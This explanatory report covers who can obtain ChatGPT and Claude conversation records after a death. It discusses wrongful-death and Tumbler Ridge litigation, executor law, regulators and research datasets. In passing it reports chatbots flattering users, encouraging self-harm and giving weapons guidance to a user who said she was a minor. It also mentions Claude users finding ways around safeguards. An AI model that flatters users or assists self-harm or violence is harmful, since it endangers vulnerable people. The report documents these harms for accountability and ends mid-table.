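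### Is OpenAI choosing which chats to disclose?

Critics who compare the two cases say OpenAI insists on the full record when the chats help its defense and withholds the chats when they might not. OpenAI says these lawsuits involve private information that needs care in a public court, and that it submitted Adam's transcripts under seal for that reason.

The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI. The Raines already had their son's chats and had quoted them in public, so the company was entitled to respond with the rest of them, whereas Adams's executor was asking for another person's conversations.

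Privacy is still a weak reason for withholding the final chats from everyone. OpenAI could have given them to the lawyers alone, under the kind of restriction it used for Adam's chats. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out important circumstances. They often do, which is a good reason to give a family's lawyers the full record before they file.

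Courts can order disclosure quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A judge ordered the company to give her lawyers copies of his chats by April 17, eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The ex-boyfriend was alive and was not the one suing, so his claim to privacy was at least as strong as Soelberg's.

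### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2026 a California judge grouped the Raine and Adams lawsuits with ten others against OpenAI. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and that the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The order paused all the cases until the court system assigned one judge to the group. During the pause, the two sides had to keep negotiating over unfinished discovery, but neither could file a motion to force the other to produce anything.

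By July a judge was planning the next steps for about two dozen lawsuits, and the families' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation could last for years. The Habib family's lawyers expect their case to join the group.

On April 13, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss Lyons's lawsuit or pause it until the state cases finish, because the Adams case concerns the killing of Soelberg's mother and Lyons's concerns Soelberg's suicide (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Lyons, lists the case as active before a different judge, William Orrick. The firm describes Seeborg's decision as the denial of a motion to dismiss, but he decided only that the case didn't have to wait, and did not rule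 on whether her claims against OpenAI are sound.

None of these orders settled whether either estate will get the final chats.

### What US law gives an executor

Most US states have adopted a 2015 model law, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (RUFADAA). It gives rights to the dead user's personal representative (the executor named in a will or an administrator appointed by a court), so being the user's parent or widow is not enough.

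The law looks for the user's wishes in this order:

1. **An online tool.** If the company lets users decide what happens to their data after death, that choice overrides the will.
2. **The will or a similar document.** It applies if the user made no choice with an online tool.
3. **The terms of service.** They apply if the user left no instructions.

Under RUFADAA, the representative can get the content of communications only if the user consented or a court orders it. The company must disclose other digital property unless the user prohibited this or a court decides otherwise. That property includes a catalog of the user's communications, with dates and times but no text.

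Chats may or may not count as content under RUFADAA, which borrows its definition from the Stored Communications Act. An essay on the personal site veda.ng treats them as content, but courts have not settled whether the Act covers chatbots. If it does, a family needs consent or a court order; otherwise, a chat is arguably ordinary digital property, which the company has to hand over by default. In the Tumbler Ridge case, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies, which could help an executor.

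The most important decision on the Act's rules for dead users is *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017). After John Ajemian died in 2006, his brother and sister, as his personal representatives, asked Yahoo for his emails. Yahoo refused, arguing that the Act prohibited disclosure. Massachusetts's highest court held that a personal representative can give the consent the Act requires, even if the user never consented while alive. Even with consent, though, the Act allows a company to disclose emails but does not require it to, so the siblings still had to deal with Yahoo's terms of service.

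### Inheritance in Europe

In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further, holding that a 15-year-old girl's contract with Facebook passed to her parents as her heirs, just as her letters and diaries would have. Her parents wanted to read her messages to find out whether her death had been suicide, but Facebook had locked the account. In 2020 the court added that a USB stick holding a PDF of more than 14,000 pages was not enough, and that Facebook had to let them browse the account itself.

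Facebook had argued that the girl's friends expected their messages to stay private. The court rejected this argument, which would be even weaker for ChatGPT because no other person takes part in the conversation. German parents of a ChatGPT user who has died would therefore have a good claim to any chat history that still exists, although the court has not decided a chatbot case.

Because the GDPR does not cover the dead, each EU country sets its own rules. In France, heirs can get the data they need to settle an estate unless the dead person left other instructions. Italy lets relatives exercise a dead person's data rights for family reasons that deserve protection. An Italian user can forbid this in writing, but the ban can't stop others from defending their interests in court, an exception that would help a family suing a chatbot company.

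### What the companies offer

Google's Inactive Account Manager is the kind of online tool that RUFADAA gives priority to. A user chooses how long the account must be inactive, from three to 18 months, and names up to ten people to receive data she selects. She can also have the account deleted. A user who wants her family to have her Gemini chats is better off choosing a short period, because Google deletes chats after 18 months by default. If the user left no plan, relatives can ask Google to close the account and, in some cases, to release data, but Google does not give them the password.

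Facebook lets a user name a legacy contact to look after her profile once the company has turned it into a memorial. The contact can't read her private messages. A user can also choose to have her account deleted when she dies.

OpenAI had no policy for dead users in December 2025, and it does not appear to have introduced an equivalent tool since. The veda.ng essay notes that OpenAI's terms let users keep ownership of their content, but that this "does not give a widow a download button." OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature now lets an adult choose one person to be notified of a serious concern about suicide. The 22-year-old in the earlier example could have named his friend, and the alert might have brought help, but the feature would not have given anyone his chats after he died.

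### An executor's request, step by step

Suppose the young man died on September 10, 2026, without a will. He had deleted the chats from his last week but left several months of older ones in his history. His parents can't unlock his phone.

1. **Asking OpenAI to save the chats.** The last of the deleted ones should disappear by October 10. A letter from a lawyer announcing a lawsuit should work better than an ordinary request, because US law requires a company to keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect to be sued.
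2. **Getting authority over the estate.** The parents apply to a probate court, which appoints his mother as administrator on October 20. If nobody has sent the lawyer's letter, the deleted chats are already gone.
3. **Sending the request.** She sends OpenAI the death certificate, the court's appointment and proof that the account was his. Under RUFADAA the company has 60 days to respond, until December 19. It should at least give her the catalog, which could confirm that he used ChatGPT every night.
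4. **Asking for the text.** Her request is likely to stall here. Her son used no online tool and left no will, so she can't show that he consented. OpenAI can insist on a court order.
5. **Going to court.** OpenAI can ask for a finding that disclosure would not violate the Stored Communications Act, which brings back the unsettled question of whether the Act applies. It can also ask for a finding that the estate needs the chats. Wanting to know why he died may not count. A possible lawsuit against OpenAI is a better reason, because the estate may own part of that claim.
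6. **Receiving the chats.** If she wins, OpenAI may choose whether to give her access to the account or a copy, and it may charge a reasonable fee. RUFADAA does not require it to provide anything her son had deleted.

She could spend months on this and receive the older chats but not those from the last week. If the lawyer's letter did save those conversations, she would probably have to sue OpenAI and ask for them in discovery. She should also ask for his saved memories, which might be evidence too, because the lawsuits in the California group list ChatGPT's memory among the features that allegedly made users dependent on it.

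The Raines avoided nearly all of these steps because they could open their son's phone. Access can depend on whether a family knows a passcode, which has nothing to do with what the dead person wanted or how strong the family's case is.

### What the dead user wanted

The woman who told ChatGPT about her biopsy had not told her husband. If she died without a will, a court might well appoint him to administer her estate, and he could then ask for the conversation in which she explained why she was hiding the biopsy from him. RUFADAA protects her by requiring her consent. Under the German approach, her heirs would generally inherit the account, so anyone there who wants secrecy would be safer deleting their chats or leaving clear instructions.

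Deleting a chat is a less clear instruction for after death. The young man may have deleted his because he never wanted his parents to know, because he feared they would find out in time to stop him, or out of habit. RUFADAA lets the company withhold whatever the user deleted, regardless of the reason.

Secrecy is a sensible default when nobody suspects the company of causing the death, because relatives can usually find bank accounts and insurance policies without reading someone's private conversations. The default makes less sense when the family has a plausible claim against the provider, because refusing access then protects the company as well as the user's privacy. A judge could ask a neutral lawyer, rather than OpenAI, to review the chats and give the parents only the parts about their son's death, along with the chatbot's replies.

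This would work only while the company can read the chats. OpenAI plans to offer encryption that would prevent anyone else, "even OpenAI," from reading a user's messages. A court order against the company would then produce nothing the family could read, and they would need the user's device or key.

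## Who can examine the records after a death or an attack?

The government of British Columbia asked OpenAI for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, and the company refused. The province sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, joining the victims' families. On December 3, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the public could read most of the conversations.

The rules described here come from British Columbia, the United States, the European Union and Britain, as of early December 2026.

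### What an investigator needs

The chats show what the user and the chatbot wrote to each other. To find out why the chatbot answered as it did, and what the company knew, an investigator also needs records that users never see.

| Record | What it can show | Is it in the user's own export? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete chats, with replies | Whether the chatbot encouraged the user, refused or suggested help | Yes, except erased chats, and for one account only |
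| Model version and hidden instructions | Why the chatbot answered as it did | The model's name, but not the exact version or the instructions |
| Safety flags and scores | When the company's software noticed a problem | Probably not |
| Reviewers' notes and decisions | What staff recommended and who overruled them | Probably not |
| Links between accounts | Whether a banned user came back | No |

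The exact version of a model matters because companies change a model without renaming it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. An investigator who knew only that someone had used GPT-4o that month could not tell which version had replied.

OpenAI agreed in May to make its export tool easier to understand and use within six months, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. That should help living users, but the export would still leave out the company's internal decisions.

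The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits center on those decisions. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim two OpenAI employees who reviewed the shooter's account considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Even a complete set of chats would not include what the two employees wrote or how their superiors answered them.

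### The order to unseal the Tumbler Ridge chats

OpenAI and Sam Altman wanted the court to keep thousands of the shooter's messages sealed. US courts start by presuming that filings are public. In a lawsuit between X and the data company Bright Data, another judge of Corley's court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, wrote in *Order re Motions to Seal* that a court may seal filings that are "more than tangentially related to the merits" only for "compelling reasons." ChatGPT's replies to the shooter are plainly related to whether OpenAI was negligent.

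OpenAI therefore had to give specific reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. It relied partly on British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley called this a "vague reference," according to The Canadian Press. She noted that the requests had been pending for more than a month and that no person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest.

That answer is strong against OpenAI, which was speaking for people who had not asked it to, but weaker for anyone the shooter mentioned in her chats. A classmate or relative may not know they were named, and so could hardly have objected. They still have some protection because, according to Faisal, the order also keeps some identifying information sealed.

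OpenAI also argued that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) were still investigating the attack. Publishing evidence can harm an investigation, for example by letting witnesses adjust their accounts. But the RCMP had not asked Corley to seal anything, and they could judge better than OpenAI whether publication would harm their investigation. The province opposed secrecy.

The company also cited the Stored Communications Act but did not show that it applies to ChatGPT. Faisal adds that Corley found the company had not shown this for the shooter's second account either.

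Corley considered a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations. Mother Jones had published two articles that fall, at least one of them drawing on several unnamed sources. The public therefore read parts of the record through leaks before any official body released it. Leaks can expose what a company would rather hide, but the leaker chooses the passages, and readers can't check what came before or after them.

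### What stays hidden

Corley allowed only the narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had proposed. The main one covers "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. That redaction is easy to defend, since readers can learn that ChatGPT gave such advice, and a court can judge how serious it was, without the public getting the instructions.

Corley refused another request from the plaintiffs, to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She reasoned that the case depends largely on how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems, including its alleged replies to sexual requests. Redacting those replies would have hidden some of the evidence for the plaintiffs' own claim. Still, Corley could perhaps have sealed the most explicit sentences and described them publicly, much as she did for weapons.

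She ordered the release for December 8. The two sides have until December 17, 14 days after the ruling, to work out how to submit the weapons passages under seal. Faisal reports that they also have seven days to discuss redactions to the complete logs, and that the plaintiffs will file new complaints on December 8 with long quotations. The first release may therefore omit part of the record.

The order covers documents filed in court. It would not open chats that a company gives an opponent in discovery if neither side files them. Those chats can stay private under a protective order. The order on filed documents also does not bind the state judge in the Raine case, where OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal.

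The lawsuits could also end before anyone outside OpenAI sees the reviewers' notes. On November 18 the company asked the court to dismiss all 41, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games, and that OpenAI had no duty to warn the police. California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had compared ChatGPT to a therapist. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist."

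That is true, but it fits awkwardly with Altman's proposal that conversations with an AI should be as private as those with a doctor or lawyer. Therapists have a duty to warn as well as a duty of confidentiality, and a company that wants similar confidentiality should expect legislators to ask whether it should also have a duty to warn.

### Which other bodies can demand the records?

| Body | What it can demand | What the public usually learns |
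|---|---|---|
| Coroner in British Columbia | Evidence from people and organizations within reach of the province's law | An inquest is public and ends with findings and recommendations |
| US state attorney general | Documents and testimony, under consumer protection law | Little until the state sues or settles |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony from companies across the country | Little until it brings a case, settles or publishes a study |
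| Privacy commissioner in British Columbia | Documents from organizations that handle residents' data | A report, sometimes years later |
| Committee of the US Congress | Documents and testimony | Hearings are usually public; the committee chooses which documents to release |

**Coroners.** British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest into the Tumbler Ridge deaths on March 3. It will consider how online platforms share information with the police. But Lethbridge Herald (2026) reports that Baidwan has no power to compel OpenAI, an American company, to take part. He expects most businesses to cooperate because it is in their interest. OpenAI may be less willing because it faces 41 lawsuits over the same events.

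The chats could still reach the inquest through the police, whose investigation Baidwan described as a key source, according to Island Social Trends. However, a police copy would contain only what OpenAI supplied. When the company reported Darren Zhou in Florida, the file had his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, and an inquest could establish little about the chatbot from a file like that. Mackin (2026), in *Coroner's Inquest Ordered Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting*, reports that the inquest's date depends on when the Coroners Service finishes its own investigation.

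**Privacy commissioners.** British Columbia's privacy commissioner can order companies to produce documents, and OpenAI is challenging one such order. The Canadian Press reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that the commissioner's office asked the company in February for its policies and for "the specific interactions" between its applications and the shooter. OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September, which OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review. OIPC's *Newsroom*, the commissioner's list of announcements, dates news of the challenge to October 27.

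The commissioner wants to know whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately in its replies, including whether those replies could influence behavior. The families are asking a similar question, but the commissioner does not have to prove that OpenAI caused a death.

OpenAI's positions in Canada and the United States are hard to reconcile. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that in September the company argued that the lawsuits belonged in British Columbia, partly because courts there could more easily compel the evidence. Within weeks it was fighting an order from the province's privacy office to produce evidence. In California it then cited the province's privacy law as a reason for secrecy. The company can reply that it meant witnesses and records located in Canada, and that letting a regulator read a file is different from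 publishing it. But according to the individual plaintiffs, nearly all the account reviewers were in California, so moving the case to British Columbia would make the most important witnesses harder to reach.

The legal scholar Scassa writes in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that large American companies seem to like disputing Canadian commissioners' jurisdiction. Scassa's other examples are Facebook and the facial recognition company Clearview AI, whose dispute is still going through the courts in three provinces.

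Privacy commissioners publish their findings when they finish an investigation. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) presents four Canadian regulators' findings on how OpenAI developed ChatGPT. That investigation ran from 2023 to May 2026, far too long for anyone trying to save a deleted chat.

**American regulators.** The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation began that summer. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so the public may not see the documents unless the agency sues or settles.

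The agency can also study an industry without accusing anyone. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they monitor companion chatbots' effects on children. Such studies usually end in a public report on practices across companies, which is useful for policy but gives a family no information about a relative's death.

State attorneys general can use subpoenas in much the same way, and their investigations usually become public when they file a complaint, as Florida's attorney general did against OpenAI in June. Both they and the FTC might have trouble getting users' messages if courts decide that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, because consumer protection cases are mostly civil and these agencies could not normally get a warrant. They could still ask for statistics, internal emails and reviewers' instructions, or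 get chats from families who already have them.

**Legislatures.** A committee of the US Congress can subpoena a company's documents and publish them, though members of the majority party usually decide whether it does. Foreign legislatures have less power over American companies. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg ignored a summons from a Canadian parliamentary committee. In 2018 a British committee did obtain internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and it published about 250 pages of them. It could force an American software executive to hand them over only because he was visiting London and had them with him.

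### What companies must log and report

The EU's AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs, but most consumer chats will fall outside the rule. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems will have to record events automatically while they run, and their providers will have to keep the logs for at least six months. The requirements were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most such systems. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people confide in it. Even when a system is covered, its event log does not have to contain the conversation.

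Another part of the Act does apply to the companies behind the largest chatbots. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay." A death counts even if the system led to it only indirectly. A voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed gives a company ten days to report a death after learning that its model was involved. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking these rules.

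The reporting duty is weak because the company first has to accept that its model was involved. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. If a similar death happened in Lyon, OpenAI might not report it, and the AI Office might learn of it from a newspaper. The Act also keeps reports largely confidential and does not require the company to save the user's chats.

Two relevant California laws took effect in January 2026. From July 1, 2027, the one on companion chatbots will require companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe how they handle suicidal messages. The reports must leave out personal information, and the office will publish the data. A high number of referrals could mean that the chatbot often suggests help or that many of its users are in danger, and nobody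 could tell which without reading some of the conversations.

The other law, on frontier models, requires their developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Under the law, harm to people counts as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 of them and the AI contributed in one of a few specified ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people and injured 27, according to Faisal, which is below that threshold even if every injury was serious. The law also exempts these reports from public records requests.

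None of these laws would have made OpenAI keep the shooter's chats or tell the public about them.

### How deletion can outrun an investigation

Suppose the shooter had deleted an ordinary, unflagged chat on the day of the attack, and nobody had told OpenAI to keep it. The real investigations would have reached it too late:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | The deleted chat |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | The attack | The 30-day period starts |
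| March 3 | The coroner orders an inquest | Nine days left |
| March 12 | | OpenAI should have erased it |
| June | The privacy commissioner opens an investigation | Gone for about three months |
| September | The commissioner orders OpenAI to produce documents; the province sues | Gone for about six months |

If a US agency had sent a preservation request on February 11, OpenAI would have kept the chat for 90 days, until May 12, or until August 10 with an extension. The commissioner's order didn't come until September, so someone would have had to get a warrant for the chat while OpenAI still had it.

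Under the Stored Communications Act, only American agencies can compel a company to hand over these records. A Canadian coroner would have to ask the police to go through US authorities, or ask OpenAI to release them voluntarily.

Thousands of the shooter's real messages survived. OpenAI may keep content it has banned, and after an attack of that size it had good reason to expect lawsuits and save the evidence. A suicide like the 22-year-old's in the earlier example attracts much less attention. If the police see no crime and don't know that he used ChatGPT, they have no reason to request his records.

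Britain has tried to solve this for children. Under a 2025 law, once a coroner notifies the regulator Ofcom of an investigation into a child's death, Ofcom can order online services to preserve the child's data. The coroner doesn't have to know first what the data contains. The power doesn't apply when an adult dies. It also depends on Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers some chatbots, including those that search the web, but may not cover all of them.

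### An accident investigator for chatbots

Some researchers want a permanent body to investigate software failures the way the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board" in *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (2016), before chatbots like ChatGPT existed.

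The NTSB is separate from the agency that regulates airlines, so it can criticize that agency too. It can subpoena evidence but cannot punish anyone or force a company to follow its recommendations. Federal law keeps its conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits for damages, which gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to hide mistakes from it. Families can still use the underlying facts in court. The law also bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit voice recordings, though the agency can release the relevant parts of a transcript.

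A chatbot investigator with these powers could have ordered OpenAI on February 11 to preserve both of the shooter's accounts and everything the reviewers wrote about the first one. The investigator could have read these records in private and published a report on who recommended what, quoting the relevant passages but leaving out the weapons advice. The families could have learned this much without having to win a dispute over sealing. The public might also have learned whether OpenAI's new reporting criteria fix whatever went wrong in June 2025.

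One objection is that there would be too many cases to investigate. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of 800 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. An investigator could look into only a tiny fraction of the deaths among them. It could start with cases in which a coroner or doctor has found that the person talked to a chatbot about dying in the few weeks before their death.

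Causes would also be harder to establish than in most crashes. Investigators can test a broken part of an aircraft, but they can't find out what a dead man would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently. This is a good reason for a board not to declare that a chatbot caused a death. The board could still find that a safety filter failed, or that a company's staff took a week to read a flag, which would be useful to know whatever caused the death.

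The privacy objection is more serious. Pilots are at work and know they are being recorded. A chatbot user may have told the chatbot things that she kept from her family, and a state investigator would read them without her consent. The rule on cockpit recordings suggests a partial answer, since the board could publish findings and short excerpts instead of the whole record, but some people would reasonably object to investigators reading it at all. A board would also have trouble with foreign companies, as Canadian regulators have had with OpenAI.

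Investigators also cannot examine records that have been deleted. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it before it recorded over the accident. Congress responded by requiring 25-hour recorders on new airliners. A similar rule for chatbots, requiring companies to keep everyone's records longer, would reduce the privacy of hundreds of millions of people to help a few investigations. Letting coroners order a company to preserve a dead person's account on the day they learn of the death would save much of the same evidence without requiring a new agency.

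## What can outside researchers study?

Outside researchers can read several million chatbot conversations, most of which users exchanged for free access, shared by link or donated. Companies store far more that outside researchers can't read. To study those, researchers depend mainly on the companies' own statistics, although in 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups query its data.

The studies described here run to early December 2026. The legal rights of access are those of the European Union and Britain.

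### Free chatbots

The two best-known public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, came from websites that offered free access to chatbots in exchange for visitors' agreement that the researchers running the site could publish what they wrote. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from 2023, many of them from a site where people compared rival models. WildChat is larger and more recent. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of WildChat containing nearly 3.2 million conversations with OpenAI's models. That version omits toxic conversations, which a researcher studying harm might particularly want to read.

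Visitors to the sites that collected WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M were not typical chatbot users. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and many attempts to test a model's limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Mireshghallah and Li add that many WildChat users could not afford a paid service or lived where none was available. People with secrets also had good reason to avoid a site that published what they wrote.

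The conversations are also short. After Pham and colleagues cleaned the WildChat data, the median conversation contained 45 words from the user, and the average user had seven conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that general collections like WildChat miss the long exchanges in which vulnerable people come to harm.

### Shared links

In 2025 The Washington Post analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link and the Internet Archive had preserved. According to Above the Law's *Washington Post Analysis Shows We Are Talking Too Much*, people talked about their emotions in about 10% of the chats. ChatGPT began its replies with "yes" or "correct" more than ten times as often as with "no."

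People choose which chats to share, and they may prefer ones in which the chatbot agreed with them or said something funny. The second finding could therefore overstate how often ChatGPT agrees with its users. The collection also includes chats that people made public by accident.

### Donated chats

In data donation, users export their conversations and give them to researchers. Donors can supply months of chats and explain what was happening in their lives at the time.

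Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used donated chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* to study people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They recruited participants through an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and through the Human Line Project, a support group that removed identifying details before passing chats on. Relatives could also donate logs, and one log ends with the user's suicide.

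The final sample had 19 people and 391,562 messages, an average of about 20,000 per person. The researchers defined 28 categories of behavior and used a Gemini model to label every message. They checked 560 of its labels against their own, and 78% matched. They also read every message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%.

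The figures on violence are less reliable. The paper reports in one place that the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of 82 cases, but in another it gives 17%. It also gives 17% for how often the chatbot *discouraged* violence, so the 17% for encouragement may be a mix-up.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest. The romantic message may not be the reason, because someone already attached to a chatbot is more likely both to express love and to keep writing.

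The study cannot show how common such cases are. All 19 people had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions. Donors may also have deleted or withheld embarrassing chats.

Surveys reach more people but collect less evidence from each. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 first-hand and second-hand reports and identifies delusions in 102 of them. Respondents described events from memory. The researchers have not published the full answers, to protect respondents' privacy, but others can apply for the coded data.

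### What companies publish about their users

OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming conducted the largest academic study of ChatGPT users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reported that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. According to the HBS AI Institute, the study used about 1.1 million de-identified conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million, probably because the study drew more than one sample. Software removed personal details and sorted the messages into categories, and no one on the research team saw the messages.

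By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages.

The sample excluded deleted chats, banned accounts and users who said they were under 18. So it would have missed the last week of the 22-year-old who deleted his chats every night, and an account like the one OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shootings.

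Anthropic publishes similar reports on Claude. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%, or about five conversations in 250,000, so that figure could easily double or halve from one week to the next.

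Another Anthropic study, from November, examined 207,049 sessions to see how people use Claude for research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Anthropic concedes that such analyses often answer the company's questions, not those of outside researchers.

### How Clio summarizes chats that nobody reads

Anthropic produces many of these figures with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Suppose its sample includes the woman's conversation about her biopsy:

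1. **Extract.** A language model reads the conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wants. It has instructions to leave out private details, so it might write "asks how to share a medical result with a spouse."
2. **Cluster.** Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together. Hers might join other questions about telling relatives bad news.
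3. **Apply a minimum size.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Describe.** Another model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. **Check.** A model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5 and removes those that reveal too much.

An analyst using Clio sees a summary of each group of conversations and the group's size, but not what users wrote. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it put 94% in the right category. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

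When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorized staff can trace results back to individual accounts.

The minimum group size protects the woman, but it also hides rare harms. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find an isolated extreme case and doesn't show what people do after a chat ends. If only a handful of users a week had a conversation like the young man's last one, Clio would discard the group or merge it into a larger one about distress.

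### Outside researchers using Clio

In spring 2026 Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own Clio studies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the results. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford researchers found that more than half involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. The Oxford researchers found that users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

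The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but the company chose research teams it already knew, paid for the analysis and reviewed every result before handing it over. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) states that the company removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study because they described ways around its safeguards. Anthropic has published what the researchers received, so anyone can check their analysis of the summaries.

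However, nobody outside Anthropic can check the summaries against the conversations. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the original conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users. Anthropic withheld the answers to one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had distorted them, but a less obvious error could have gone unnoticed.

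Questions about harm are especially prone to this. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will report a fault, however small, in nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore warns against using Clio's groups to measure how often harm occurs. The original Clio paper tested accuracy only for conversation topics, while the Oxford study depends on judgments about users' emotions and the model's behavior.

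### Which questions about harm can each source answer?

| Source | Who chooses the conversations | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbots | Visitors who accept publication | How a chatbot answers many kinds of request | Most long, private conversations |
| Shared links | Users who share a chat, sometimes by accident | What it says in chats that people pass on | Chats that people keep to themselves |
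| Donated chats | Users who report harm, or their relatives | How a conversation went wrong, message by message | How many other users had the same experience |
| Company statistics | The company | How common a topic or warning sign is | Individual cases, rare harms and deleted chats |

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. This indicates the scale of the problem, but not whether ChatGPT helped those people or harmed them. The donated chats contain dangerous chatbot replies, but only 19 people donated them.

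None of these sources can show how often chatbots cause harm. Researchers would need to follow a large group of users, compare their chats with what later happened to them, and account for who was already ill. Only the companies have enough conversations for such a study, and they would have to link those conversations to health or death records. Researchers can't use the 20 million chats that OpenAI produced in its copyright case, because a court order limits their use to the lawsuit.

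### How often can researchers recognize someone in an "anonymous" chat?

Removing the name from a conversation record still leaves details such as the user's job, town, illness and writing style. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that a chatbot draws out more of these details by asking questions. Someone who mentions knee pain, for example, may then explain when and where she hurt herself and what she was doing.

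In December 2025, after removing some identifying details, Anthropic released 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people about their use of AI at work. Several experiments have since measured the risk that people can still be identified from such records.

| Experiment | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
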